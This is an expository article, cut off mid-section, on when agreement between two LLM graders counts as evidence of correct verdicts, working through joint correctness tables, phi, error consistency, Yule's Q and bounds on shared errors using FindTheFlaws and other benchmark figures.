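# Agreement between two AI graders as evidence of reliability: shared and complementary errors

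## Graders, verdicts and answer keys

Researchers and companies use large language models (LLMs) to grade the work of other language models, a practice usually called LLM-as-a-judge. One model answers a set of questions, and a second model, the grader or judge, reads each answer and returns a verdict. The verdict may be a score, a choice between two answers, or a single word such as "correct" or "flawed". The appeal is mostly practical, and Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) cite low cost and ease of use in *No Free Labels*. They also raise a concern by analogy, that if a student cannot answer an exam question, there is little reason to trust that student to grade the exam without an answer key.

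An answer key is a set of reference labels, often written by human experts, used to decide whether a verdict or an answer is right or wrong. Keys contain mistakes too. Good keys for long reasoning take a lot of expert time, so evaluators often have only a small one, or none. In that case, they run a second grader on the same items and report how often the two graders agree.

Studies add a second grader for different reasons. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used three judges from different companies because, if judges disagree, the results depend on an arbitrary choice of judge. A judge may also favour its own output or that of a model from the same family. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) added judges from other model families to guard against this. The scores given by two Anthropic models, Sonnet and Haiku, correlated at 0.94, while those given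 by Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correlated at 0.66. Sometimes a second model replaces the answer key. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of identity claims by AI agents, was meant to check a model's labels against a hand-coded set but used a second model's labels instead.

In each case, agreement is meant to give some assurance that the verdicts are correct. The question is when a second model's agreement adds evidence for a verdict, and when both models have made the same mistake.

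### A case with a key: FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets for which experts have already settled the answers. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with some legal questions. In the basic set-up, a grader reads a question and a long worked solution, checks the reasoning, and ends with one word, CORRECT or FLAWED. The match task checks whether this verdict matches the answer key. The second task, error-grading, uses only the flawed solutions and requires the grader to name the error that the experts found.

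In the medical set, Adversarial MedQA, the solutions to grade are explanations written by a version of GPT-4. The team chose exam questions so that this model got about 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians answered each question and criticised the explanation without seeing the official answer, reporting a median of 29 minutes per question. The team set aside the 97 of 319 questions for which neither clinician arrived at the official answer, leaving 62 sound solutions and 160 flawed ones.

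The science set, GPQA Diamond Plus, has planted errors instead. Each of its 191 questions appears once with a correct solution and once with a deceptive one. A model drafted the deceptive solutions, and experts accepted or reworked them with the aim of fooling non-experts. The mathematics set works similarly. One of its correct solutions shows that the rational numbers form a group under the operation a∗b = a+b+3. The flawed version drops a 3 while checking associativity and wrongly concludes that they do not.

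A grader can go wrong in two directions. A false accept passes flawed work, and a false reject fails sound work. Published tables often use other names for these, and the names depend on which class counts as "positive". Recchia and colleagues treat CORRECT as positive, so their "specificity" is the share of flawed solutions that a grader rejects, and their "recall" is the share of sound solutions that it passes. Subtracting each from one gives the error rates:

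| Grader | Medicine: false accepts | Medicine: false rejects | Science: false accepts | Science: false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 0% | 32% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 2% | 25% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 6% | 4% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 5% | 8% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 0% | 4% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 67% accurate on both the medicine and science sets, but it made different kinds of errors. In medicine it passed nearly everything sound, but also 44% of what was flawed. In science it caught almost every planted error, but also rejected most of the sound solutions. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, and neither would a single figure for how often it agreed with another grader.

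The imbalance can be just as large in a grader that makes few errors. In Zhu (2026), *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of required points. Under 5% of its verdicts were wrong, but nearly all the errors were false acceptances. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present.

In the error-grading task, a grader can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 38 of the 160 flawed medical solutions, but its explanation matched the clinician's in only 8 cases. That count is somewhat uncertain because a Claude model decided whether two explanations matched, and clinicians differ among themselves about what is wrong with an argument. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*. The strongest grader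 on this set, OpenAI's o3, named the error the expert had identified in 80% of the flawed medical solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician doing the same task.

### What "the graders agreed" can mean

One of the medical items concerns a woman taking long-term anticoagulants after a clot in her leg travelled to her lungs. The task is to use her blood tests to identify which of five clotting factors comes first in the pathway her treatment targets. GPT-4 produced a long argument for factor X. The reviewing clinician objected that the tests indicate a pathway that begins with factor VII.

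Suppose two models answer this question themselves. They agree if both choose factor VII, which is correct, or if both choose factor X, which is wrong. If one chooses factor X and the other chooses factor II, they disagree and both are wrong.

Suppose the same two models now grade GPT-4's written argument. The right verdict is FLAWED, and the only wrong verdict is CORRECT. If both graders are wrong, they must therefore agree, whether or not their reasoning had anything in common.

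So a report that two graders agreed may mean that they gave the same verdict, that both matched the key, or that both gave the same wrong answer. With two possible verdicts, the first of these is just the other two added together, and only a key can separate them. Disagreement is more informative in one respect: exactly one of the graders must be wrong. (It takes a key to find out which.)

A shared mistake is more informative when there are several possible wrong answers. If two models miss a four-option question and each picks at random among the three wrong options, they will choose the same one a third of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that something leads both models to the same wrong option, even if it is only that one option is unusually plausible. When the only verdicts are CORRECT and FLAWED, two graders that are both wrong always give the same verdict, so the match provides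 no such evidence. Their explanations can provide a little when both reject a sound solution, because they may claim to find different errors, but if both pass a flawed one, there is no alleged error to compare.

The number of options also affects ordinary agreement. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives the simplest case, in which two people who label items at random agree on half of them when there are two equally likely categories and on a third when there are three. Chance therefore produces more raw agreement in a binary grading task than in one with more categories.

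The clotting example also uses the same kind of table in two ways, each time sorting items by which of the two models was right. When models answer questions, each item is a question, and a model is right if its answer matches the key. When models grade answers, each item is a proposed solution, and a model is right if its verdict matches the key. A shared failure in answering means that neither model solved the problem, while a shared failure in grading means that both accepted a flawed solution or both rejected a sound one.

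A model's ability to grade answers to a question is related to its ability to answer the question itself. Krumdick and colleagues compared models' grades with human judgments, separating the questions each model could answer from those it could not. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o scored 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on the rest. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but Yi 1.5 34B, a weaker grader, did about equally badly on both. If two models cannot answer a question, that is a reason to distrust their joint verdict on someone else's answer to it, but how often they will both be wrong has to be measured on graded work.

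### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a grading procedure is reliable if repeating it, or having another grader run it, gives much the same verdicts. It is valid if it measures what its users mean it to measure, which here is whether a solution is sound. A procedure can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high.

Agreement between graders is direct evidence only of reliability. This reasoning comes from work on human annotators. In *Inter-annotator Agreement*, Artstein (2017) explains that agreement shows the annotation process is reproducible, provided that annotators have written guidelines and work independently. Their agreement then reflects a shared understanding of the guidelines rather than discussion of particular cases. Reproducibility is necessary for correct labels but not sufficient because, as Artstein and Poesio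 note, two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

A judge can give stable verdicts while missing changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after the claims were edited. Some edits changed only the style and should have left the verdict the same. Others changed the claim itself, for instance by extending a result about one river basin to all of them, and should have changed the verdict. Human annotators classified the edits. At a matched level of stability, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Chen and colleagues compare the extreme case to a thermometer welded to one reading. Two judges that always gave the same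 verdict would likewise agree perfectly, even when both were wrong.

Statistics that don't require an answer key can also mislead. Zhu computed a standard measure of internal consistency and got 0.5223 on the verdicts of one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.5231 on verdicts with no errors. The score reflected a property of the test items, so it could not serve as a grade for the judge.

Recent benchmarks differ in how carefully they separate agreement between graders from validity. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research-integrity norms, reports that two judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 verdicts, and adds a human audit of 1,000 responses as a separate check. *SLR-Eval* (2026), on software specifications, also reports agreement among LLM judgments separately from their agreement with people. Nine LLM judgments were unanimous on about 86% of decisions. A single LLM judgment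 agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, and the two reviewers agreed with each other 89.6% of the time. The comparison between LLM and human judgments is evidence about validity, at least to the extent that the reviewers were right.

The four judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a legal benchmark, ranked the competing models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. *Magis-Bench* takes this to suggest that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. That may well be true, but four judges with a shared preference for longer or more polished answers could agree just as closely. A ranking also averages over many items, so it can be stable even when individual verdicts are wrong.

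### What a second verdict can add

Agreement still has some value, and the medical items in FindTheFlaws give a sense of how much that value can vary. About 28% of those solutions are sound, compared with 42% of the ones GPT-4o passed, so its approval was some evidence that a solution was sound. If Llama 3.3 70B passes the same solution, how much more confident should we be that it is sound?

The two graders' separate error rates are compatible with any figure from 42% to 58% for the share of sound solutions among those that both passed. At 42%, Llama passes every flawed solution that GPT-4o passes, so its approval adds no evidence that a solution is sound. At 58%, their false accepts overlap as little as the totals allow. If their false accepts were unrelated, the share would be about 49%.

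The realistic end of such a range depends on whether graders tend to fail on the same items, and there is evidence that they do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were unrelated. By that study's estimate, the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges.

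## The table of joint correctness

Two graders' separate scores don't determine how much their errors overlap. Measuring the overlap requires counting item by item, using only items that both graders judged and that have an answer key.

Suppose graders A and B each judge the same 200 solutions. Each verdict is right if it matches the key's label and wrong otherwise. Each solution then falls into one of four groups: both graders right, only A right, only B right, or both wrong. The joint correctness table gives the number of solutions in each group.

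Suppose A is right on 160 solutions (80%) and B on 150 (75%), so A makes 40 errors and B makes 50. If both are wrong on 30 solutions, then A alone is wrong on 10, B alone is wrong on 20, and both are right on the remaining 140.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The totals in the margins are the two accuracies that a benchmark would normally publish, but many different tables have the same margins. Medical researchers face the same issue when they give two diagnostic tests to the same patients. *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Suzuki, 2006) points out that one can derive each test's separate results from the paired table, but not the reverse.

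The count is meaningful only if each line refers to one item. *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) compared 17 models using result files from HELM, a public collection of benchmark runs. The method can match items by their identifiers, or by a hash (a short fingerprint) of the question text in case the identifiers differ between runs.

The table also needs a rule for missing verdicts. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, kept only the questions on which every model gave a readable answer, which cut one sample of 500 questions to 453 and another to 400. The missing answers clustered on particular models and questions, so the remaining questions were not a random subset. The alternative is to count a missing answer as an error, but that puts formatting failures in the same cells as wrong judgments. In *FindTheFlaws*,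 GPT-4o has slightly fewer graded items than the other models because it sometimes failed to produce a well-formatted verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) counts failed outcomes as incorrect when it reports accuracy, but measures shared error only on claims where both procedures gave a verdict.

### Three tables with the same totals

If A's and B's errors were unrelated, B would be wrong on a quarter of A's 40 errors, just as it is wrong on a quarter of everything else. That gives 10 shared failures. The table above has 30, so its errors are correlated. A pair with only 4 shared failures would have complementary errors, because each model would tend to be right where the other is wrong. All three cases are possible with accuracies of 80% and 75%:

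| | Correlated | Independent | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | 120 | 114 |
| Only A right | 20 | 40 | 46 |
| Only B right | 10 | 30 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Agreement | 85% | 65% | 59% |
| Share of agreed items that are wrong | 17.6% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Oracle accuracy | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| Share of A's errors that disagreement exposes | 25% | 75% | 90% |

Choosing the pair of graders with the highest agreement would mean choosing the pair whose agreement is least reliable. The correlated pair agrees on 170 solutions, 140 of them correctly and 30 wrongly. The complementary pair agrees on 118, and 4 of those are wrong.

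This happens because the accuracies are held constant. Moving from the independent table to the correlated one adds 40 agreements, 20 on solutions that both graders now get right and 20 on solutions that both now get wrong. One kind cannot increase without the other. Kim gives this as an exact identity, in which the average of the two error rates equals the both-wrong rate plus half the disagreement rate. In the three tables, this is 15% + 7.5%, 5% + 17.5% and 2% + 20.5%, which each sum to 22.5%.

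The identity also lets a reader recover the whole table when a paper gives two graders' accuracies and their agreement rate on the same items, with two possible verdicts. The share of items both graders get wrong is the agreement rate plus the two error rates, minus 1, divided by 2. The other cells follow by subtraction. For the correlated pair, the share is (0.85 + 0.20 + 0.25 − 1) / 2 = 0.15, or 30 solutions out of 200.

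Oracle accuracy is the share of items outside the both-wrong cell, where at least one model is right. It is the upper limit on the accuracy of choosing between the two verdicts. Reaching it would require knowing which model to believe each time they disagree, and a vote can't settle this because it would always be tied.

The last row matters when people use a second grader to decide which items to check by hand. A, the better model, makes 40 errors. In the correlated table, B disagrees with A on 10 of them, so a reviewer who looks only at disagreements will miss the other 30. In the complementary table, the reviewer would see 36 of the 40. This takes more work, because there are 82 disagreements to read instead of 30, and A was right in most of them.

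Accurate graders often agree even when their errors are independent, so high agreement is not in itself a bad sign. For this reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* does not use raw agreement to measure shared error. It calculates how often two procedures would be right together or wrong together if their errors were independent, which for A and B is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 65%. Two independent graders that were each 95% accurate would agree on 90.5% of items, and fewer than three in a thousand of those agreements would be wrong. An agreement rate of 85% or 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how accurate each grader is.

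Recent models can closely resemble the correlated pair. *FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark on financial documents, has models classify passages by type. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra were equally accurate on a common set of 483 passages. At least one of them was wrong on 43 passages, and both were wrong on 27. Because they made the same number of errors, each must have been the only one wrong on 8 of the other 16. Each model therefore made 35 errors, for an accuracy of 92.8%, and both were right on 440 passages. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on two or three passages instead of 27. The models were both right or both wrong on 97% of the passages, so even always picking the correct model when only one was right would raise accuracy only to 94.4%.

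### From correlation to shared failures

The both-wrong rate depends on how often each model errs and on how strongly the errors go together. Phi measures the second factor separately, as the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two models' verdicts when each error is coded as 1 and each correct verdict as 0. It is 0 when errors coincide exactly as often as independence predicts, positive when they coincide more often, and negative when they coincide less often.

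Write p₁ and p₂ for the two error rates. Independence predicts a both-wrong rate of p₁p₂. The amount by which the real rate exceeds this is the covariance of the two columns, and phi is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A column of ones and zeros with error rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

both-wrong rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

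For A and B, p₁p₂ is 0.05 and the square root is about 0.173. The correlated table has a phi of 0.58, which adds 0.10 to give a both-wrong rate of 0.15. The complementary table has a phi of −0.17, which takes away 0.03 and leaves 0.02. (Phi is one of several indices of overlap, and kappa is another.)

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study what they call false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets of true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from the probability it gave to answering yes, and also from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, a pair of models jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims on average. Independent errors at the same rates would have produced 5.4%, more than half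 of that, and correlation added the other 3.7 points.

A lower phi doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. Two graders that each err on 40% of items, with no correlation between their errors, are both wrong on 16%. Two graders that each err on 10%, with a phi of 0.5, are both wrong on 5.5%. The second pair is more correlated but makes about a third as many shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found real cases like this. On Geometry of Truth, a set of short factual statements, the least correlated pair of models jointly accepted 4.9% of the false claims, while the pair with the fewest shared errors accepted 0.6%. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

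### What two accuracies can prove

Most published results give accuracies and no joint counts. A reader then can't calculate phi, but the two error rates still limit how much the errors can overlap. Two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. And if one model errs on 70% of items and the other on 60%, there isn't room for the errors to avoid each other, so they must coincide on at least 30%. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

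max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ both-wrong rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

For A and B, the bounds are 0 and 20%, or 0 to 40 shared failures. At the upper bound, B makes all of A's mistakes and ten more. Ranges this wide are typical of accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of items, but the true figure could be as high as 5%.

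The upper bound also sets the scale for the share of errors that disagreement exposes:

share exposed = 1 − both-wrong rate / min(p₁, p₂)

The share of the better model's errors that disagreement reveals ranges from zero, when the other model makes all the same errors, to 100%, when the two never fail together. In the probe experiments it averaged about 40%, so disagreement missed most of the better probe's errors.

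The lower bound is zero whenever the two error rates add up to less than 100%, as they nearly always do for good models. It becomes useful for graders that lean heavily towards one verdict, because their errors are concentrated on one kind of item. Adversarial MedQA, the medical set in *FindTheFlaws*, provides an example. The results are from 2025 and the models are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any pair of graders.

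In the results of Recchia and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B passed 76.2% of the flawed medical solutions and GPT-4o passed 52.2%. These rates add up to 128.4%, so the two models must have passed the same solution in at least 28% of cases. This overlap can't exceed 52%, GPT-4o's own pass rate. If the models' errors were independent, the overlap would be 0.762 × 0.522, or about 40%. Of the 159 flawed solutions that both models graded, both passed between 45 and 83.

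That conclusion about shared failure is firm, and it follows from two separately published numbers, so no one needs to rerun either model. It doesn't show that the models' errors were correlated, though, since 28% is well below the 40% that independence predicts. Each model passes flawed work so often that this much overlap is unavoidable.

The same calculation proves much less about the stronger graders from that year. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each passed a little over a fifth of the flawed medical solutions, so the share that both passed could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. If their errors were independent, it would be about 5%. Only the item-level verdicts would show how much their errors overlapped.

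Two graders can also reject so many sound solutions that some of their errors must overlap. In the science set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 62% of the sound solutions and Llama 3.3 70B rejected 46%. These rates add up to 108%, so at least 8% of the sound solutions must have been rejected by both graders.

A bias towards answering yes had a similar effect in the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues. When they used the models' own yes-or-no answers as given, the lower bound on shared errors was above zero for just over half of the pairs. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the median lower bound was 17% of the false claims, and the median actual overlap was 33%.

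### Laying out many pairs and datasets

The bound for Llama and GPT-4o depends on looking at flawed solutions separately. Over the whole medical set, Llama was 45% accurate and GPT-4o 62%. Their error rates of 55% and 38% add up to 93%, which is less than 100%, so the lower bound on shared errors is zero and the published accuracies alone don't show that the models shared any errors. Both models graded almost all the sound solutions correctly, so including those solutions hides how often they failed on the flawed ones.

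For this reason each pair of graders needs separate counts for sound and flawed work. Medical statistics has a standard layout for this. Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, a program for comparing two diagnostic tests, puts patients with and without the disease in separate rows and gives each combination of test results its own column. Here is the same layout for the two graders, filled in as far as the published figures allow:

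| True label | Both pass | Only Llama passes | Only GPT-4o passes | Both reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 61 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Flawed | 45 to 83 | 38 to 76 | 0 to 38 | 0 to 38 | 159 |

The counts for sound solutions are exact, because Llama passed all 62 and GPT-4o passed 61. For flawed solutions, the four counts are known only as ranges, but knowing any one of them would determine the others to within one item. The earlier estimate that 42% to 58% of the solutions passed by both graders are sound comes from this table. The low end is 61 sound solutions out of 144, and the high end is 61 out of 106.

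The columns are verdicts, so "both pass" means both graders are right in the top row, where solutions are sound, and both are wrong in the bottom row, where they are flawed. The total number of shared failures is the number of flawed solutions that both passed plus the number of sound solutions that both rejected. Summing each column gives raw agreement, which doesn't require an answer key.

Pooling the two rows too early can also make errors look correlated when they aren't. Suppose Llama's and GPT-4o's errors really were independent on flawed solutions. They would share about 63 errors there and none on the sound solutions. Someone who had only the pooled error rates of 55% and 38% would expect about 46 shared errors in total. Finding 63, they would conclude that the models' errors were correlated, with a phi of about 0.3. But the excess would come entirely from mixing one group of items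 that both graders find easy with another that both find hard. (Pooling can even reverse a comparison.)

Datasets also need to be kept separate, because a pair's overlap can change from one task to another. Madhyastha measured overlap by dividing the number of items both models failed by the number that at least one failed. For GPT-5 and Grok 4, this was 73% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, and 61% on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. A combined figure would mostly reflect whichever benchmark contributed more errors.

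Each pair of models needs its own table on each dataset. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 models need 105 tables per dataset. Gorbett and colleagues use one row per pair and dataset. They have 498 rows rather than 525 because one of their five datasets covers only 13 of the models. Each row lists the two models, whether they come from the same family, their separate error rates, their joint error rate and phi. The order of the models in a row doesn't show which one is checking the other, because the joint counts are the same either way.

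A layout like this should also keep the raw counts, eight for each row if both true labels are present. Counts can be added together later, but percentages can be combined only if the reader knows what each one is a percentage of. For example, with one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs shared errors on 8.8% of false claims but 6.2% of all claims. A reader who compared the first figure with another study's version of the second could mistake a difference in denominators for a difference in how often pairs share errors.

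Averages over pairs can hide most of what matters to someone choosing two graders. On Geometry of Truth, pairs of probes jointly accepted 4.0% of false claims on average, but individual pairs ranged from 0.6% to 18.4%. Rows with very few errors also need care, because two strong models that make only one to three errors each can show 0% or 100% overlap by chance. Madhyastha suggests that overlap is most reliable when each model has at least about ten failures. The table should therefore show the counts next to any percentage, ideally with a confidence interval.

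## Measures of how far errors overlap

The 200-item table with 30 shared failures has an overlap of 0.15, 0.57, 0.58, 0.82 or 0.91, depending on the measure. Here are the five measures for that table and three others with the same accuracies, 80% for A and 75% for B. In the last column, B makes all 40 of A's errors and ten more, the most overlap these accuracies allow.

| | Complementary | Independent | Correlated | Maximum overlap |
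|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared failures | 4 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Both-wrong rate | 2% | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Phi | −0.17 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Error consistency | −0.17 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Yule's Q | −0.57 | 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | −0.38 | 0 | 0.82 | 1 |

### Phi and its ceiling

Phi, the correlation between the two models' errors, follows directly from the raw counts. Multiply the two agreement cells, subtract the product of the two disagreement cells, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

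phi = (140 × 30 − 20 × 10) / √(160 × 40 × 150 × 50) = 4,000 / 6,928 = 0.58

The maximum phi for A and B is 0.87. To reach 1, they would have to fail on exactly the same items, but B makes ten more errors than A. Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, derives the limits for any pair of error rates. If one model errs on 20% of items and another on 80%, phi can't exceed 0.25, even when the second fails on everything the first fails on. Error rates also limit how low phi can go. If two models each err on 20% of items, their phi can't be below −0.25.

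Despite this, phi is the right input for one common calculation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gets its estimate of two independent judges from a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi)

Here k is the number of graders. For A and B the formula gives 2 / 1.58, or about 1.3 votes. Adding graders with the same average phi helps less and less, because the total can never exceed 1 divided by that average. The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, and it requires an ordinary correlation, so it works with phi but not with kappa. The same paper criticizes kappa for mixing up dependence with how common errors are. That criticism is fair, but it partly applies to phi too, because phi's maximum also depends on the error rates.

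### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) investigated whether image-recognition networks and people use the same strategy to identify objects. Because the two could be equally accurate with different strategies, the researchers compared their responses image by image, using a measure they called error consistency.

The calculation starts with the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. For A and B this is 85%. Independent errors would give 65%, as the previous section showed. The last step divides the excess over independence by the largest excess that perfect agreement would give:

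error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

This is Cohen's kappa, computed on right-or-wrong marks. Despite the name, the measure counts joint successes as well as joint failures, and 140 of the 170 agreements in the table are successes. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the name is imprecise, but they kept it because accurate systems agree on most items anyway, so most of the information about strategy comes from the few errors.

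Making the same errors is necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but it isn't sufficient, so a high score doesn't prove that they work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that go through different steps but always produce the same output.

Papers on LLM judges often report Cohen's kappa computed on the graders' verdicts, which differs from error consistency. Suppose that 100 of the 200 solutions are sound and 100 are flawed, and that each grader's errors are split equally between the two groups. Each grader then marks 100 solutions CORRECT, so the chance agreement used in ordinary kappa is 50%. On the independent table, where the graders agree on 65% of solutions, ordinary kappa is 0.30 while error consistency is 0. Ordinary kappa is above zero here only because both graders are better than chance at telling sound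 work from flawed work. On the correlated table, ordinary kappa is 0.70 and error consistency is 0.57. Readers therefore need to check whether a paper's kappa was computed from the verdicts or from whether each verdict was right.

Phi and error consistency are equal when two models have the same accuracy. Otherwise, error consistency is slightly closer to zero. The choice between the two measures rarely matters for models of similar accuracy. For A and B, for example, phi is 0.577 and error consistency is 0.571.

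### Kappa as a rate of copying

What does an error consistency of 0.57 mean in practice? Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give the number a concrete reading. Imagine two models with the same accuracy. On each item, the second model copies the first with probability c, whether the first was right or wrong. Otherwise it answers independently. The two agree on every copied item, and on the rest they agree as often as chance predicts:

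observed = c + (1 − c) × expected

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives exactly c. So if two graders are each 80% accurate and have an error consistency of 0.5, they agree as often as if the second had copied the first on 100 of 200 items. They would agree by chance on 68 of the other 100, for a total agreement of 84%.

Two models that learned the same misconception from the same web pages would produce the same table without any copying. The reading also fails for complementary errors, which give a value of −0.17, because a probability can't be negative.

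When accuracies differ, Klein and colleagues show that kappa equals c multiplied by a second factor, which depends on the mismatch:

kappa = c × 2a(1 − a) / (1 − expected)

Here a is the accuracy of the model being copied, so the result depends on which model that is. If B copies A, the factor is 0.32 / 0.35 and c is 0.625. If A copies B, the factor is 0.375 / 0.35 and c is 0.53. Both explanations fit the 200-item table perfectly, so the table gives no reason to prefer either. The factor is 1 only when the model being copied is right on exactly half the items. Klein and colleagues, who mostly compare networks with people, therefore recommend choosing items that people get right half the time.

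### What unequal accuracies do to the score

The gap between two models' accuracies limits how often they can be right or wrong together. With accuracies of 80% and 75%, they can do so on at most 95% of items, which limits error consistency to at most 0.86. This is only slightly below the usual maximum of 1, but the limit falls quickly as the gap widens.

A second grader chosen for its low error consistency or phi with the first can still be useless as a check. For example, a strong grader that is 95% accurate and a weak one that is 60% accurate make 10 and 80 errors on 200 items. If the weak grader shares all 10 of the strong grader's errors, disagreement between them exposes none of the strong grader's mistakes. Yet error consistency is only 0.15 and phi only 0.28, the highest values possible at these accuracies.

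One remedy is to compare the overlap with the maximum that the graders' accuracies allow. A and B would share 10 failures if their errors were independent and can share at most 40, so their 30 shared failures are (30 − 10) / (40 − 10), or two-thirds, of the way from independence to the maximum. Dividing either phi or error consistency by its maximum also gives 0.67. The adjusted figure for the strong and weak graders is 1, but it does not reflect the 70 errors that the weak grader makes alone.

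Error consistency can't show how far errors overlap when either grader is perfect, because that grader has no errors to compare. A perfect grader agrees with another grader exactly as often as the other is right, which is also the rate independence predicts, so error consistency is 0 whatever the accuracy of the other grader. If both are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and has no value. Ekström defines phi as 0 in these cases. Such a zero isn't evidence that the two graders fail on different items.

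### Yule's Q

Yule's Q avoids the ceiling. When A is right, B is right on 140 items and wrong on 20, which is odds of 7 to 1. When A is wrong, B is right on 10 and wrong on 30, which is odds of 1 to 3. The first odds are 21 times the second, and Q rescales this odds ratio to run from −1 to 1:

Q = (21 − 1) / (21 + 1) = 0.91

R Documentation's *Yule {psych}*, a manual page for statistical software, describes Q in terms of pairs of items. In some pairs, both models got the same item right and the other wrong, so judging by these marks, A and B found the same item harder. The table contains 140 × 30 = 4,200 such pairs. It also contains 20 × 10 = 200 pairs in which each model got right the item that the other got wrong. Q is the first number minus the second, divided by their sum.

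Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) point out in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* that Q always has the same sign as phi and is at least as large in absolute value. They preferred Q partly because it is simpler to calculate. However, a Q of 0.91 will look alarming to a reader used to ordinary correlations, even though the same table has a phi of 0.58.

Q can reach 1 even when the graders' error rates differ greatly, but it does so as soon as either disagreement cell is empty. Suppose A makes one error in 200 items and B makes 80. If B also fails on A's one item, Q is 1. If B gets that item right, Q is −1. Phi would be about 0.09 in the first case and −0.06 in the second, which better reflects how little one item can establish.

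### The both-wrong rate

The both-wrong rate may be the most useful number for someone who acts on a verdict whenever two graders agree. Here it is 30 / 200, or 15%. If there are only two possible verdicts, this is the share of all items on which that person would accept a wrong verdict. The rate doesn't show whether the cause is weak graders or correlated ones.

The both-wrong rate changes if every right mark becomes wrong and every wrong mark becomes right, whereas phi, error consistency and Q stay the same. For example, two graders who are accurate on 80% and 75% of items, and both wrong on 15%, have a phi of 0.58. Swapping right and wrong makes them accurate on 20% and 25% and raises their both-wrong rate to 70%, but their phi is still 0.58. Kuncheva and Whitaker, who call the both-wrong rate the double-fault measure, tested ten measures of diversity on groups of classifiers that vote.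 The measures that change under this swap tracked the accuracy of the vote slightly better than those that don't.

The same 30 shared failures make up 75% of A's errors, 60% of B's errors, and 50% of the items that at least one model failed, which is Madhyastha's ratio.

### Which wrong answer

None of the measures so far shows whether the models gave the same wrong answer. Suppose the 200 items are four-option questions, and A and B chose the same wrong option on 18 of the 30 shared failures. The rate of identical answers when both are wrong is then 60%, compared with one-third if each model chose among the wrong options at random.

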